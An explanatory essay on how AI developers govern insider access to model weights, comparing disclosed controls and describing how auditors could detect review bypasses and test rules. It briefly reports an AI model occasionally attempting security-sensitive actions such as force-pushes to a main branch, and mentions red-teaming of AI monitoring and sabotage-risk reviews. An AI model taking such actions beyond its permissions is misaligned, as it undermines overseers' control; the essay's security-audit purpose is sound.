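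Anthropic kept the exclusion in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, and again in April. In August, according to rud.is, the company said that no frontier developer, including itself, currently meets the standard of stopping sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers.

This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the policy's 2026 rewrite as saying that security must now protect against insider threats. The policy also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive. The statements are compatible if Anthropic's own commitment covers only basic insiders and the recommendation describes a standard that nobody has reached yet. In that case, Anthropic would also fall short of the recommended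 standard if its chief executive can ask for access to the weights.

### What Anthropic added in 2026

In an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that people review code before it enters the company's shared codebases, including the large majority of nontrivial code used directly for infrastructure or model development but only some research code. A Claude model also checked proposed changes, mainly to infrastructure, for errors and for differences between their intended and actual effects. For example, it might have flagged a pull request called "update list" that gave its author access to the model weights.

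The same update describes invariant tests, which check that a change hasn't broken a rule that should always hold. Anthropic's example is a test that two machines are still blocked from communicating with each other. A similar test for access rules could fail any change that let someone outside an agreed list read the weights. It would have stopped the three-line change that let in nine contractors, provided it first expanded each group into its individual members.

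By August, Clinton described a process in which AI agents approve some code and people later reread a sample of those approvals. Either the statement about human review had gone out of date within months, or it had never covered everything a reader might have assumed. An auditor should therefore ask for the rule in force on a given day and the setting that enforces it.

On 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. This is probably more valuable than adding another approval step, since people with standing access don't need anyone's approval to use it. But the company gave no figures, so the cut could have been from 500 accounts to 450 or from 50 to 5.

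Anthropic deliberately left out some of the missing details. The February and April reports both state, in almost identical sentences, that a second employee must approve requests for access to the weights. Both attach a note to that sentence saying that Anthropic has removed some content. Anthropic gave public safety as the reason in February and the protection of intellectual property in April. The missing text could be a technical detail of no interest to anyone else, or a list of people who don't need the second approval.

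### The two accounts compared

The table covers what the 2024 and 2025 documents disclose about the controls that determine how many people it takes to change an access rule. Where an entry is "Not stated", the company may still have a strict rule that it prefers not to describe, just as OpenAI prefers not to describe how it detects intruders.

| | OpenAI, June 2024 | Anthropic, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
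| Approval before a merge | Multi-party approval for the deployment branch; number not stated | Additional reviews on some changes; number not stated |
| Who can change the review rules | Not stated | Teams own critical paths; who can change the rules is not stated |
| Who can bypass review | Exceptions allowed with compensating controls; holders not stated | Aims to reduce exceptions and bypasses; holders not stated |
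| Changes made in a cloud console | Automation enforces the expected configuration; who can make such changes is not stated | Security review of infrastructure changes; console changes not mentioned |

Both companies give the most detail about the ordinary route, in which somebody proposes a change and colleagues approve it, and the least about routes that would take only one person. They have a reasonable excuse for not naming the administrators who can switch off a rule, since a foreign intelligence service could use the names to choose whom to bribe. But a company could publish the number of these administrators, or the number of times anyone bypassed review in the last quarter.

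### What outside standards ask for

Anthropic says its security programme incorporates standards from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Two of the controls are directly relevant to access rules. Under CM-3, an organisation decides which kinds of change it will control, reviews each proposed change with security in mind, and records the decision. Under CM-5, it restricts who can make changes.

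Neither of these requires two people, but an optional addition to CM-5 called dual authorization requires two qualified people to approve and carry out a change. NIST leaves dual authorization out of its standard sets of controls, even the set for high-impact systems, and lets each organisation choose which parts of its systems to apply it to. A company could require two people for every change to its production servers, leave out the settings page of its code host, and still truthfully say that it uses dual authorization. Readers therefore learn little from a company's claim to follow SP 800-53 until it names the controls and the systems they cover.

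SLSA, the framework for protecting software from tampering, has separate tracks for building software and managing source code. Only the highest level of the source track requires two-party review of every change to a protected branch. Anthropic mentions SLSA in connection with verifying signatures in its build pipeline. That verification would show that a program came from a particular build, but would not by itself show how many people approved the code. Even the highest source level would not cover s.iyer's change in the cloud console, because that change had no source code.

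OpenAI was still choosing its standards in 2024. It called the protection of weights a "bespoke security problem" and said it was evaluating existing standards together with its own controls. It mentioned work by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, as a possible later addition.

The law covers this control only indirectly. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the riskiest models should guard against insiders as well as outside attackers and limit who can access the weights. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, and it largely leaves the choice of mechanism to them. A company that carefully reviewed every new name on its access list, but let one administrator switch the review off, could argue that it had followed the code.

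### Why sampling approved changes misses the rest

Anthropic also holds a SOC 2 Type 2 report, for which an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. Auditors commonly test change control by choosing perhaps 25 changes from a list and checking that each has the required approvals. This is a sensible test of whether reviewers follow the procedure.

An auditor who samples merged pull requests can't find a change that avoided the procedure. The invented developer's cloud log for September has 200 permission-changing events. If the 190 traceable ones came from 60 merged pull requests, an auditor who samples 25 of those will probably find two approvals on each, as will one who reads all 60. Because s.iyer added f.marsh to weights-team from the command line, her change isn't among the 60, and a larger sample wouldn't make an auditor more likely to find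 it.

The auditor has to start from the cloud log. A random sample of 25 of its 200 events has a 12.5% chance of including hers. Matching all 200 events to merges is much better, since a program can match most of them and leave only ten for a person to examine.

The comparison should also run in the other direction, from merges to the log. Suppose the security team merged a change that removed c.okafor from weights-team, but the pipeline failed that afternoon and nobody ran it again. The pull request would show the removal as merged, but he would still have access. An approved change with no matching event in the cloud log is therefore also worth asking about.

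Both comparisons cover only changes made during the audit, and s.iyer's administrator rights may be older than the log. The auditor therefore needs a list of everyone who can read the weights or change permissions today, with a merge or other recorded decision for each person. The most common finding will probably be old access with no recorded decision, mostly held by people who once had a good reason for it.

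### The records an auditor needs

Five kinds of evidence would answer most of the questions that the published accounts leave open:

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| History of the review rules | Whether anyone weakened a rule, even for two minutes | Old entries expire; downloaded rulesets omit the bypass list |
| Bypass events | Who merged a change without meeting the rules | An exemption skips the rules without a prominent signal |
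| Accounts able to change permissions | Who could give access without a pull request | A simple list omits people who can act through a server or reset a colleague's login |
| Cloud log matched to merges | Which changes had no review | The log may omit the identity provider and outside services |
| Everyone who can read the weights today | Whose access predates the rules | Copies of the weights may be stored elsewhere |

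GitHub keeps ruleset history for 180 days, less than half the year that an annual audit covers, so the company has to start copying the history long before the audit.

The auditor should also collect the records directly, using an account that can read settings and logs but can't read weights or change anything. Otherwise, one of the administrators under examination may prepare the files. Even an honest administrator can make mistakes, such as exporting the rules from one repository and forgetting that the pipeline also reads from another.

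Auditors have reason to request records of blocked attempts as well as successful ones. Anthropic reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 very rarely took security-sensitive actions such as trying to force-push to a repository's main branch, which means overwriting the branch's history without the usual merge. If the branch's rules reject such a push, no permission changes, so matching the cloud log to merges won't reveal the attempt. The security team should still hear about a run of rejected pushes to access-rules, whether they come from a person or an agent.

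### Trying to break the rules

Records show what people did, and settings show what should happen if somebody tries something new. To find out what really happens, the auditor has to try it. The company can set up a test repository and an empty test group under the same rules as access-rules and weights-team, so that a successful attempt gives nobody access to real weights. The auditor could then try these:

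| Attempt | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Write a change directly to the main branch | The code host rejects it |
| Merge a pull request with one approval | The code host refuses the merge |
| Add a name after both approvals, then merge | The approvals lapse |
| Add a test account to the group from the cloud console | The deny rule blocks it and the security team gets an alert |
| Switch off the ruleset from one administrator's account | The change waits for a second person |

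At the hypothetical developer as first described, the last attempt would succeed immediately. The auditor should repeat the other attempts from several kinds of account, since a rule that stops an ordinary engineer may not apply to an administrator or to a program on the bypass list. The auditor should also compare the test group's configuration with the real group's, because someone may have configured the test group more carefully for the audit.

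Some evidence suggests that this sort of testing finds problems that documents don't show. According to rud.is, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI use. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. That exercise tested the monitoring of AI agents, but a company of Anthropic's size seems able to afford three weeks of similar work on access rules.

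### Who could do the checking

An outside reviewer can see details that would be unwise to publish. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was based on an unredacted version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR judged that the report mostly presented its evidence clearly but that more analysis would help in some places. The same arrangement would suit access rules. The company could show a reviewer its bypass list, and the reviewer could publish one sentence saying whether any one person can give themselves access to the model weights.

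Anthropic has a procedure that could lead to this. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July covers how to select external reviewers and what access they get. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that can appoint members of Anthropic's board, may ask for a review of a risk report. It had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi, who thinks it should next time.

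The August report contains a review by Claude. According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and the codebase for the review. A model with that access could compare thousands of cloud events with merges in an afternoon, which is tedious for a person. But Anthropic built the reviewer and decided which systems it could read, so an outsider would still need to check that those systems included the settings pages and the cloud logs.

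An auditor the chief executive can dismiss is in much the same position as r.tanaka. A body outside the chief executive's control should choose the auditor and receive the findings directly, including the list of people who could obtain the weights by acting alone.
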